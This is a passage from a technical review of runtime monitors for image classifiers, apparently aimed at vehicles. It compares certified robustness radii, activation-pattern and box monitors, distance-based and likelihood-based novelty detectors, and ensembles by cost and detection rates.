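| Incomplete verification, one call | digits, 100 units | 0.24 s | desktop processor | Liu and colleagues |
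| Randomized smoothing | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 3.7 s | GPU | Leino and colleagues |
| Lipschitz certificate | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.04 ms | GPU | Leino and colleagues |
| RR-BS | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 17 ms | two GPUs | Yan and Weng |
| RR-Fast | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 1.2 ms | two GPUs | Yan and Weng |
| Highest softmax value | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 1.0 ms | two GPUs | Yan and Weng |

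A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 ms for each frame. On these figures, only the Lipschitz certificate and the gradient-based estimates fit within that time. The GPU times are averages over many images, so a single frame may take longer.

### Certified radii as an error detector

Liu and colleagues tested whether the radius separates right predictions from wrong ones. They measured it for the first 100 inputs in each of six categories: correctly classified images, misclassified images, and images produced by each of four attacks. Two of the attacks used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the cruder attack described earlier, with steps of 0.1 and 0.05 per pixel. The other two, Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump, look for the smallest change that fools the network. Carlini–Wagner has full knowledge of the network, while HopSkipJump uses only its answers.

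Their smallest network read handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 30 units each and was 95.82% accurate. At 11 seconds per call to the complete verifier, one exact radius took more than a minute and a half. For a larger convolutional network with 98.62% accuracy, they could not obtain exact radii even after several days, so they used certificates from an incomplete verifier. The share of inputs rejected depends on the threshold:

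| Threshold | Correct predictions | Natural errors | FGSM (0.1) | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0% | 49% | 62% | 89% |
| 0.008 | 2% | 66% | 88% | 96% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.012 | 8% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.014 | 13% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Out of 10,000 ordinary inputs, the network gets 9,862 right and 138 wrong. A threshold of 0.010 catches about 104 of the errors and rejects about 296 correct predictions. Because errors are so rare, roughly three in four alarms are false. Accuracy on the accepted inputs rises from 98.62% to about 99.6%. A threshold of 0.014 would leave only about 4 errors but reject nearly 1,300 correct predictions.

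The rates are rough because each is based on 100 inputs. In a second, random sample, the rates at the 0.010 threshold were 80% for errors and 4% for correct predictions. But the two samples of errors are not independent, because the digit test set contains only about 138 errors for this network, and two samples of 100 must therefore share at least about 62 images.

The results were worse on CIFAR-10, where the network was only 73.66% accurate. Over the first ten inputs of each kind, the average certificate was 0.0017 both for correct predictions and for images altered by the stronger FGSM attack. In a version of the network with a different activation function, the average was higher for the attacked images (0.0029) than for correct predictions (0.0025). Liu and colleagues attribute these results to the network's low accuracy, but they could not test this explanation because the verifiers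 of the time could not handle the layers that more accurate networks use.

They also worried that an attacker who knows about the monitor could produce images with large radii. The radii of correct predictions followed a normal distribution on 25 of 34 networks, so their proposed defence checks whether the radii of recent inputs still do. This check requires a full bisection for each input, and its results depended on the order of the inputs.

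### The radius compared with softmax confidence

Liu and colleagues did not compare the radius with the network's own confidence, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain, but Yan and Weng did. On a conventionally trained WideResNet-28 for CIFAR-10, the RR-BS radius detected errors with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.898 for the highest softmax value and 0.913 for ODIN, which adjusts the softmax and the input. But ODIN did better than the radius on the area under the risk-coverage curve (0.0035 against 0.0041, where lower is better).

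Yan and Weng then looked for a training method that would make the radius more informative. Adversarial training was an obvious candidate because it trains the network on the most harmful version of each image within a small distance. This penalises training images near the decision boundary, so the boundary moves away from the data. But the method does not distinguish images the network will later get right from those it will get wrong. A misclassified test image usually resembles images of the class it was mistaken for, so it also ends up further from the boundary.

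This explains why, in the ResNet-18 result reported earlier, both groups of radii grew but the AUROC did not. AUROC depends only on how the radii rank, so multiplying every radius by the same factor would not change it. Reversing the procedure, so that the network trained on the least harmful version of each image, shrank both groups of radii and did not help either.

Their own method, radius-aware training (RAT), trains on the most harmful version of images that the network classifies correctly and the least harmful version of those it gets wrong. On the WideResNet-28, it raised the AUROC of the radius from 0.926 to 0.959. But ordinary adversarial training reached 0.955 on this network and the reversed procedure 0.950, so the failure on the ResNet-18 does not apply to every network. The gap between RAT and adversarial training is smaller than the variation between runs.

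The full comparison shows how much of the improvement comes from the training and how much from the radius. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the false alarm rate at 95% detection:

| Images and network | Softmax, conventional training | Softmax, RAT | RR-BS radius, RAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.898 (59%) | 0.937 (34%) | 0.959 (14%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.924 (38%) | 0.941 (20%) | 0.948 (17%) |
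| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.867 (52%) | 0.894 (36%) | 0.893 (34%) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.846 (56%) | 0.869 (45%) | 0.864 (44%) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.864 (46%) | 0.868 (47%) | 0.847 (53%) |

On CIFAR-10, the radius does better than the softmax of the same network. On CIFAR-100 the two are about equal, and on ImageNet the radius does worse than the softmax of a conventionally trained network. ImageNet is the closest of the three to real camera images, so the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence that the radius would do better than softmax on a vehicle.

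The radius's AUROC fell less than that of the other scores when Yan and Weng looked only at high-confidence predictions. The radius also outperformed the other scores on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, a form of covariate shift.

A rough estimate seems to be enough for this purpose. On the WideResNet-28 trained with RAT, the RR-Fast estimate had an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.963 for a much slower method designed for accuracy.

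### Comparing new inputs with past ones

A monitor can also look for instability without computing a radius. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that stores every input and its prediction. When a new input arrives, Clemont searches for earlier inputs within a set distance that received a different prediction. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and lists them.

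An alarm from Clemont proves that the network treats two similar inputs differently, although it doesn't show which prediction is wrong. The absence of an alarm proves much less, because Clemont covers only the nearby inputs that have actually occurred, while a robustness check covers every possible input near the current one. The first image of a sign near the decision boundary therefore passes without an alarm.

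Clemont's running time depends on how many past inputs it has stored, not on the size of the network, because it does not use the network's internals. A simple search compares each new input with every stored one, so it slows down as the drive goes on. Gupta and colleagues ran Clemont with a network of more than 350 million parameters and images of about 150,000 values, and each decision took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. The ImageNet test also needed machines with 256 GB of memory.

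Two photographs of the same sign can differ greatly in their pixels. Clemont can therefore measure distance between feature vectors from a separate network, which places images with similar content close together. With this measure, the monitor found fewer violations in most tests as image corruption became more severe. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the corrupted images were too far from the originals to count as similar.

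### What can void a certificate

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, and even this guarantee depends on the software that computes it. Errors commonly arise in the Lipschitz constant, which many programs calculate from spectral norms estimated by the power method. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weight matrix, and its estimates approach the true norm from below, so stopping early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large. Gram iteration, a newer method, avoids this problem because its estimates approach the norm from above.

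Ordinary programming errors can do more damage. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) describe bugs in the code that Leino and colleagues had released. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of a conventional digit classifier and doubled those of the next. The true Lipschitz constant hardly changed, but one bug made the program compute a tiny value. The program then reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. A second bug certified any input for which all the class scores were equal, although such an input lies on the decision boundary.

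Tobler and colleagues responded by writing a certifier and proving its code correct with a program verifier. The certifier takes about 8 ms per prediction and certified 95.74% of digit images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program. But it handles only simple, fully connected networks, and computing the Lipschitz bounds for a CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round every result. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) showed that rounding can break the guarantee. The danger is slight for normally trained networks, whose counterexamples had radii of at most about two millionths. A search at the usual radii found none among the test images. An attacker who controls the weights can greatly increase the danger. Murray added a million to every unit in the last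 hidden layer of the digit network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. Accuracy barely changed, but the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The search then found counterexamples for 24 of the 9,549 certified images, and for 7.9% of those certified by a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way.

Murray's own certifier requires the predicted class's lead to exceed the usual limit plus a bound on the rounding error. It took 2 to 16 ms per image on a laptop processor, whereas an incomplete verifier that also accounts for rounding took 92 to 631 ms on a GPU. Murray's certifier also reduced the 19-hour computation to about 20 seconds.

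The extra requirement has little effect on digits, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced the share of images both certified and correctly classified from 36% to 17%, or to 28% with the help of measurements made before deployment. These figures are for 32-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, which vehicle computers often use to save time and power, Murray's certifier could not certify any images.

### Certified accuracy and real disturbances

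Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies as robust at a given radius. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141, Leino and colleagues reached 58.4% in 2021. Tobler and colleagues report that the best result by 2025 was 78.1%, for networks that classify about 88% of images correctly. A monitor that rejects uncertified predictions at this radius would therefore reject about one in nine of these networks' correct predictions.

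In 2026, a design called LipNeXt extended Lipschitz certification to networks with billions of parameters. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the training set adds about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

A radius of 0.141 is very small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). Brightening every value by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255 changes the image by √3072/255 ≈ 0.22, which is outside the certified radius although nobody would notice the difference.

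Changes of viewpoint are much larger than the certified radius. If an image is half black and half white, moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes 96 values from one extreme to the other. The distance is √96 ≈ 9.8, about 70 times the certified radius. Rain and glare also change many pixels substantially, and in patterns.

A larger radius would not solve the problem. The certificate covers a norm ball, the set of all images within a fixed distance of the original. A ball large enough to include a shifted edge would also include images that should get a different prediction, such as the digits that Tramèr and colleagues redrew. A certificate for rain or a new viewpoint would need a mathematical description of the images those conditions can produce. Leino and Fredrikson point to research on rotations, shifts and physical alterations of objects, but most of it does not provide certificates.

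## Detecting novelty from activation patterns and densities

A novelty detector, unlike a robustness check, needs a record of the training data to compare the input with. To build it, an engineer usually runs the training images through the trained network and collects their feature vectors from a layer near the output. The comparison relies on the assumption that images of the same class produce similar values in such a layer and images of different classes produce different ones. Retraining the network changes the feature vectors, so the engineer has to rebuild the record.

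### On-off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduced each feature vector to a string of bits, with 1 for every unit whose value is positive and 0 for every unit that ReLU has set to zero. Their monitor stores a separate set of patterns for each class, taken only from training images that the network classifies correctly. It raises an alarm when a new image's pattern is missing from the set for the predicted class.

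An exact match is often too strict, because a unit with a value near zero can easily switch on or off. The engineer therefore chooses a tolerance γ, and the monitor accepts any pattern whose Hamming distance from a stored pattern (the number of positions where the two differ) is at most γ.

Suppose a layer has five units, and the training images of the sign "limit 30" produced the patterns 11010, 11000 and 01010. The network then assigns four new images to this class:

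| Values of the five units | Pattern | Distance to nearest stored pattern | Alarm at γ = 0? | Alarm at γ = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 0.4, 0, 1.3, 0 | 11010 | 0 | no | no |
| 1.7, 0, 0, 0.6, 0 | 10010 | 1 | yes | no |
| 0, 0, 0.9, 0, 1.2 | 00101 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 210, 40, 0, 130, 0 | 11010 | 0 | no | no |

The values in the last row are a hundred times as large as those in the first, but the pattern is the same because the bits do not record size. This matters for the extremely distant inputs that Hein and colleagues studied. Once an input moving outwards enters its final linear region, its pattern stops changing, so the monitor's output no longer depends on the input's distance.

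The set of accepted patterns grows quickly with the tolerance γ. Five units have 32 possible patterns. The three stored patterns expand to a set of 13 at γ = 1 and 25 at γ = 2, which leaves only seven patterns that could raise an alarm.

Real layers have far too many patterns to list, so Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka store them in a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one bit at a time and merges branches with the same outcome. A lookup takes at most one test per unit, however many patterns the diagram contains. To raise the tolerance by one bit, the software leaves each bit open in turn. For example, 001 becomes –01, 0–1 and 00–, which together cover 001 and its three neighbours.

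Diagrams become impractical at around 200 units. For wider layers, the engineer can limit monitoring to the units that most influence the predicted class's score. In the last hidden layer, these are the units with the largest weights leading to that class. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a newer alternative, which keeps all the patterns in an array on a GPU and compares each new pattern with all of them in parallel.

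The original experiment used a digit classifier with 98.81% accuracy and monitored the 40 units of its last hidden layer. The published percentages work out as follows for 10,000 images, of which the network misread 119:

| Tolerance γ | Alarms | Errors among them | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 6.9% | 31% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 1.6% | 63% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 0.4% | 84% |

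Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka emphasise that almost a third of the alarms at γ = 2 correspond to real errors. But at that setting the monitor misses five errors out of six. All the images came from the ordinary digit dataset, so the experiment measured error detection on familiar data and did not test the monitor on novel inputs.

A second experiment, on German traffic signs, tested only the stop sign monitor and tracked 21 of the layer's 84 units. At γ = 0 the monitor flagged 33% of the images, and the network had misclassified about one in ten of those. At γ = 3 it flagged 4.6%, of which more than half were misclassified. These percentages are very rough, since they match counts out of only 240 images, with six misclassified among the 11 flagged at γ = 3.

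### Boxes around feature vectors

A box monitor uses the sizes of the activations, which an activation pattern discards. For each class, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, record the smallest and largest value of each unit over the correctly classified training images. These ranges form a box in feature space. The monitor raises an alarm when a new feature vector lies outside the predicted class's box, even if it lies inside another class's box.

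A single box may enclose a lot of empty space, so Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling use k-means to group nearby vectors within each class and draw a box around each group. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with two units and five training vectors. Three vectors have a low first value and a high second value: (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5). The other two, (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2), have a high first value and a low second value.

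A single box runs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the first unit and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second. If the first three vectors form one cluster and the last two another, the boxes are 0.1–0.2 by 0.5–1.0 and 0.6–1.0 by 0.2–0.3. Together they have only an eighth of the area of the single box. Four new vectors show the difference:

| New vector | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes, each enlarged by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
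| (0.15, 0.7) | accept | accept | accept |
| (0.59, 0.25) | accept | alarm | accept |
| (0.7, 0.7) | accept | alarm | alarm |
| (1.3, 0.25) | alarm | alarm | alarm |

The vector (0.7, 0.7) lies in the middle of the single box, far from all the training vectors, and only the two smaller boxes exclude it. The vector (0.59, 0.25) is very close to a training vector, so an alarm there would probably be false, and slightly enlarging the boxes prevents it.

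Boxes also catch the extremely distant inputs that patterns may miss. The class scores are weighted sums of the values in the last hidden layer, so the scores can grow without limit only if at least one of these values does too, and that value eventually falls outside every box.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method by training networks on some of the classes in four image collections and using the remaining classes as novel inputs. When they also built the boxes from the test images of the known classes, the false alarms disappeared, and the detection of novel classes often barely changed. This suggests the false alarms came from too little training data. The traffic-sign collection, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, needed coarser clusters and boxes enlarged by 10%.

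The box monitor was also faster than the pattern monitor. On the digits, it checked 10,000 images in about 2 seconds while monitoring four layers, or 0.2 ms per image. The pattern monitor took 17 seconds for one layer of 40 units, and ran out of memory (8 GB) while being built for a layer of 84 units. Building the boxes took 8 seconds, but the clustering beforehand took almost three minutes.

Wu and colleagues extended the method by also drawing boxes around the feature vectors of wrong predictions. Their monitor accepts a vector that lies only in a box of correct predictions, returns "uncertain" if the vector also lies in a box of wrong ones, and rejects everything else. Frequent "uncertain" results show that the boxes are too large or that the layer does not separate correct predictions from wrong ones.

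### False alarms from small input changes

Tight boxes and exact patterns fit the training images so closely that a small change in lighting can set off an alarm. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, encountered this problem on a laboratory race track, where a network computed waypoints from camera images. The best ordinary monitor raised an alarm on 0.62% of normal images, which would be about one false alarm every five seconds at 30 frames per second.

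Cheng's solution is to allow for such changes when building the monitor:

1. Choose a maximum change Δ and the place where it occurs, which can be the input image or the output of an early layer.
2. For each training image, compute a lower and an upper limit on the value of every monitored unit, over all changes of at most Δ per coordinate. The simple range calculation that some incomplete verifiers use is enough.
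3. In a box monitor, extend the box to include these limits. In a pattern monitor, store a 1 if the lower limit is above zero, a 0 if the upper limit is zero or less, and both possibilities otherwise.

In the five-unit example, suppose a permitted change can move the second unit's value of 0.4 anywhere from 0 to 0.9, while the other units keep their bits. The monitor then stores both 11010 and 10010 for this training image.

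The limits may be wider than necessary, but they include every value that a permitted change can produce, so no input within Δ of a training image can raise an alarm. On the race track, the new construction reduced the false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate. However, some other monitors Cheng tried had no false alarms and hardly ever raised a warning.

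Cheng's robustness proof shows only that the monitor raises no alarm near the training images, whatever the network predicts there. The basic version keeps a single record for all classes, so if an attacker alters a training image by less than Δ and the network misclassifies the result, the monitor is guaranteed not to raise an alarm. A larger Δ prevents more false alarms but enlarges the region where misclassifications can go undetected.

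### Gaussian intervals and Mahalanobis distance

One unusual training image can stretch a box permanently. A Gaussian monitor is less sensitive to such outliers because it summarises each unit's values by their mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then checks whether a new value lies within 2σ of μ, a range that contains about 95% of the values if they are normally distributed.

When a layer has many units, even ordinary images usually violate some intervals. If a layer has 64 independent units, only about 4% of ordinary images (0.95⁶⁴) have all their values inside the intervals. The monitor therefore counts the violations and raises an alarm only when the count exceeds a limit, which the engineer sets using images not used to build the intervals.

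The tutorial calls the assumption of a normal distribution arbitrary and recommends Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. The inequality guarantees only that at least 75% of the values lie within two standard deviations of the mean and at least 89% within three.

Separate intervals also ignore relationships between units. Suppose two units have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their values usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The vectors (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) both lie within the intervals, but the second combination almost never occurs. Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

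D(z) = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ]

Here z is the feature vector, μ is the mean vector of a class and Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each unit and the covariance of each pair of units. In the example, D is 1.5 for (1.5, 1.5) and 6.7 for (1.5, −1.5). A detector usually computes the distance to every class and takes the smallest.

If the feature vectors of a class follow a normal distribution, a larger D means a lower probability density, so an upper limit on D is also a lower limit on density. The limit on D has to increase with the number of units, because the average of D² over ordinary images equals that number. With 64 units, a D of about 8 is typical.

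### Joining Gaussian intervals with boxes

*Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines the clusters of the box monitor with the intervals of the Gaussian monitor. The method sorts the feature vectors of each class into clusters and computes an interval for every unit in every cluster. At runtime, the monitor finds the clusters whose centres are closest to the new vector, counts how many of its values lie inside their intervals, and raises an alarm if too few do.

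The experiments measured out-of-model-scope detection. They included the network's errors on ordinary test images and left out novel and altered images that it still classified correctly. The following table shows the share of a CIFAR-10 network's errors that each monitor caught. The thresholds allowed false alarms on 10% of correctly classified ordinary images.

| Source of the errors | Gaussian intervals, no clusters | Joined monitor, 3 clusters | Mahalanobis distance, no clusters |
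|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 5% | 22% | 24% |
| Traffic signs | 19% | 39% | 57% |
| Textures | 4% | 15% | 12% |
| Changed contrast | 12% | 32% | 42% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 2% | 26% | 16% |
| Objects from CIFAR-100 | 3% | 20% | 25% |

A monitor that raised alarms at random on 10% of images would catch about 10% of the errors. Without clusters, the Gaussian intervals caught less than that in nine of the 11 tests, although their false-alarm rate may not have been exactly 10% because the limit on violations had to be a whole number. The joined monitor did better in every test but still missed most of the errors.

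The joined monitor compares less favourably with Mahalanobis distance, catching more errors in five of the 11 tests and fewer in six. Clustering made Mahalanobis distance worse, reducing its detection of ordinary errors from 24% to 16% with three clusters. This may be because each cluster contains fewer images from which to estimate the covariances.

Errors on traffic signs were easier to detect. On a network trained to read German signs, the joined monitor caught 50% of the errors on ordinary images and 63% of the errors on unfamiliar Chinese signs. The same intervals without clusters caught 22% and 36%, respectively.

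### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector stores the training vectors in a feature bank. Its score is the distance from the new vector to the k-th nearest stored vector, so it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. In the two-unit example, with k = 1, the score is 0.05 for (0.59, 0.25) and 0.50 for (0.7, 0.7). The tight boxes rejected both vectors but did not show that the second is ten times as far from the training data as the first.

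Unusual training images are a problem here too, because they can make a novel input look familiar. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that in a network trained on ImageNet, the most extreme training vectors were closer on average to some novel images than to ordinary test images. To address this, they limit how far each stored value can lie from its unit's mean, and move values beyond a chosen percentile back to that limit.

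With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, this reduced by 5.65% the share of novel plant and animal photographs that the detector accepted. Results on pictures of textures stayed the same or improved slightly. Liu, Wu and colleagues count the plant and animal photographs as close to the training data, but other researchers count them as far from it, so the gain may not carry over to novel objects that closely resemble a known class.

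### Generative models

A generative model can check the image itself for novelty, without the classifier. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. It is trained to reconstruct familiar images, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is novel. The tutorial describes a detector that passes this error to another network, together with the classifier's features and softmax values. But training that second network also requires novel images, so its designers have to guess what kinds of novelty the system will meet.

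A normalizing flow gives each image a probability density. It is an invertible network f that converts an image x into a list of numbers z = f(x) of the same size. Training makes these numbers resemble independent draws from a normal distribution. The density of the image is then

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

where p_z is the normal density and the second term accounts for how much f stretches or shrinks the space around x. The obvious detector raises an alarm when the density, which researchers also call the likelihood, is low.

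Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that such a detector can get the order exactly wrong. They trained a flow called Glow on one image collection and tested it on another. The table gives the average number of bits per pixel value needed to encode an image under the model, so a lower number means a higher likelihood:

| Training collection | Training images | Test images from the same collection | Novel images |
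|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.39 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.90 | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

The difference of about 1.1 bits adds up over the 3,072 values of an image, so the density of a typical house-number image is about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A detector that flags low likelihoods would therefore reject familiar images before novel ones.

Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, behaved the same way. Averaging the likelihoods of five flows did not help, and the gap was present throughout training. However, a flow trained on house numbers gives them a higher likelihood than it gives CIFAR-10 images.

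### Why novel images can have a higher likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to the variance of the pixel values. Suppose a model has correctly learned that a value in the training data follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. On new data with mean 0 and variance v, the average log density is

−½ log(2π) − v/2

The average log density is higher when the data's variance, v, is smaller. If the novel data have a variance of 0.25, even a model that matches the training distribution perfectly gives them an average log density 0.375 higher per value than the training data, or 1,152 higher over 3,072 independent values.

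Images of house numbers have roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, and smaller variances in all three colour channels. For flows that stretch space equally everywhere, an approximate calculation predicts that house numbers will get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, whatever the network's weights. Nalisnick and colleagues also confirmed that moving pixel values towards medium grey raises the likelihood. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood. Fog also lowers contrast, so a likelihood detector on a vehicle could treat a foggy scene as more familiar than a clear one.

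The models never generate these novel images, despite assigning them high likelihood. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain this in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* by distinguishing density from probability. A region's probability is its density multiplied by its volume, so a region with a density of 100 but a volume of 0.00001 has a probability of only 0.001. Such regions can arise around simple images, which vary in fewer independent directions than complex ones.

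Raising an alarm for unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones can still miss novel images, because some have ordinary likelihoods. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) attributes these ordinary likelihoods to differences in image complexity. After experiments with five flow designs, it concludes that detection based on their likelihoods is untrustworthy.

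Other proposals add information to the likelihood. Kamkari and colleagues estimate the local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can vary under the model. A high likelihood with a low dimension indicates novelty. This method matched or exceeded the best earlier results with the same underlying models. Earlier work trained the generative model on examples of outliers or compared the likelihoods from several models. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) approaches the problem through entropy.

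These results are a reason not to use raw image likelihood alone in a vehicle. Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour methods avoid the failure with house numbers and grey images because they work on feature vectors, but they depend on what the classifier has learned to represent.

### Choices and costs

The engineer can compare costs by counting the work for one input. In the following table, m is the number of monitored units:

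| Monitor | Main choices | Work per input | Signs of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-off patterns | layer, units, tolerance | up to m questions | many alarms on ordinary images (tolerance too small); hardly any alarms on novel ones (too large) |
| Boxes | layers, clusters, enlargement | up to 2m comparisons per box | alarms just outside the boxes (too tight); large empty areas inside them (too coarse) |
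| Gaussian intervals | layer, clusters, interval width, permitted violations | 2m comparisons per cluster checked | detection no better than random alarms |
| Mahalanobis distance | layer, one covariance matrix or one per class | about m² multiplications per matrix | unstable distances, or no inverse matrix, when training images are few |
| Nearest neighbours | layer, k, size of the feature bank | about m multiplications per stored vector | false alarms on rare but familiar scenes; searches too slow for the frame rate |
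| Generative model | design, score | a pass through a second network | plain or low-contrast images appear most familiar |

On a large network, these methods need very different amounts of computation and memory. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 2,048 units in its last hidden layer. Mahalanobis distance with one shared covariance matrix takes about 4 million multiplications per image. A nearest-neighbour search through all 1.28 million ImageNet training images takes about 2.6 billion, of the same order as running the network itself, and storing the images' features takes about 10 GB. Using a search index or storing fewer features reduces both the computation and the memory.

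The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of monitor. Hashemi and colleagues tested the joined monitor at several points in the CIFAR-10 network. It caught 22% of ordinary errors when applied to the last hidden layer before ReLU, but only 12% when applied one layer earlier. When it was applied to the last hidden layer after ReLU, just one step later, it caught less than 2%.

Monitoring fewer units usually loses less accuracy. With only the most influential quarter of the units, the joined monitor still caught 20% of ordinary errors. But its detection rate for CIFAR-100 objects fell from 20% to 12%, so testing only on ordinary errors would have hidden most of the loss.

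A monitor can also check several layers at once. Henzinger and colleagues accepted a digit only if its vectors lay inside the boxes at every monitored layer. This raised more alarms, and most of the additional ones were correct. The gain was largest for networks trained on only a few classes. A more precise shape, which adds limits for every pair of units, performed worse in one layer than boxes did in four, and took 121 seconds instead of 2.

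To choose the number of clusters, Wu and colleagues suggest dividing the single large box into a grid and counting the cells that the smaller boxes touch. In their two-unit example, the smaller boxes touch 7 of the 25 cells. If the count stays near the total, clustering has removed little empty space.

### How the network's training affects detection

A detector that works well on one network may work poorly on another with the same architecture. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, using eight collections of novel images. The versions were all trained on ImageNet but with different methods.

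A more accurate classifier did not always make novelty easier to detect. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50, about 76%, and then fell slightly. Many of the less accurate networks had undergone adversarial training, so the rise partly reflects the effect of that training. Above 76%, accuracy barely predicts detection performance, as its correlation with AUROC was only −0.08.

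The combination of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either one separately and second only to the type of novel image, at 34%. MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, illustrate why. Both training methods can improve accuracy, but they also compress the feature vectors, which increases the overlap between familiar and novel images.

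Detectors that rely on particular activation sizes degraded most under such changes, including ReAct, which cuts off unusually high values before computing a score. Nearest neighbours, relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM were more stable. GRAM compares products of unit values at many layers with the ranges seen in training. Krumpl and colleagues recommend using these more stable detectors for networks trained with strong regularisation, or else testing the chosen detector on the network in question. Their 21 detectors did not include monitors based on on-off patterns or boxes, so those monitors have to be tested separately.

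The stable detectors were poor at finding errors on familiar images. Nearest neighbours separated novel images from familiar ones with an average AUROC of 0.88, but wrong predictions from correct ones with only 0.63. GRAM scored 0.50 at detecting errors, which is chance. Using the highest softmax value as the detector gave 0.85 on the same errors, but its AUROC for novelty fell from 0.91 against correctly classified familiar images to 0.68 against misclassified ones.

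## Estimating uncertainty with ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout produce several predictions for the same image, each from a slightly different network, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the training data did not determine the answer. Unlike activation-pattern monitors and density-based detectors, they do not compare the input with a record of the training data.

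### From training to score

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, build a monitor as follows:

1. Choose the number of networks, M. The default is 5.
2. Give all the networks the same architecture but different random starting weights.
3. Train each one on the whole training set, with the images in a different random order.
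4. At runtime, run the image through all M networks and average their softmax outputs.
5. Compute a score, such as the entropy of the average, and raise an alarm when it is too high.

The members differ only because of the randomness in steps 2 and 3. Older ensemble methods also trained each member on its own random resample of the training data. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made the results worse.

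Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step, the software sets randomly chosen units to zero, which helps to prevent overfitting. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on:

1. Train one network with dropout, or take an existing network that someone trained this way.
2. At runtime, run the image through the network T times, with a new random set of units switched off each time.
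3. Average the T softmax outputs and compute a score from them, as with an ensemble.

Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that keeps a probability distribution over possible functions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues find it more plausible to view dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights, because a Bayesian estimate has to depend on the training data, but engineers often fix the dropout rate in advance.

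The costs below follow the accounting in Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*:

| Method | Networks to train | Computation per image | Sets of weights stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 1 pass | 1 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 1 | 1 pass, plus T − 1 repeats of the last layer | 1 |
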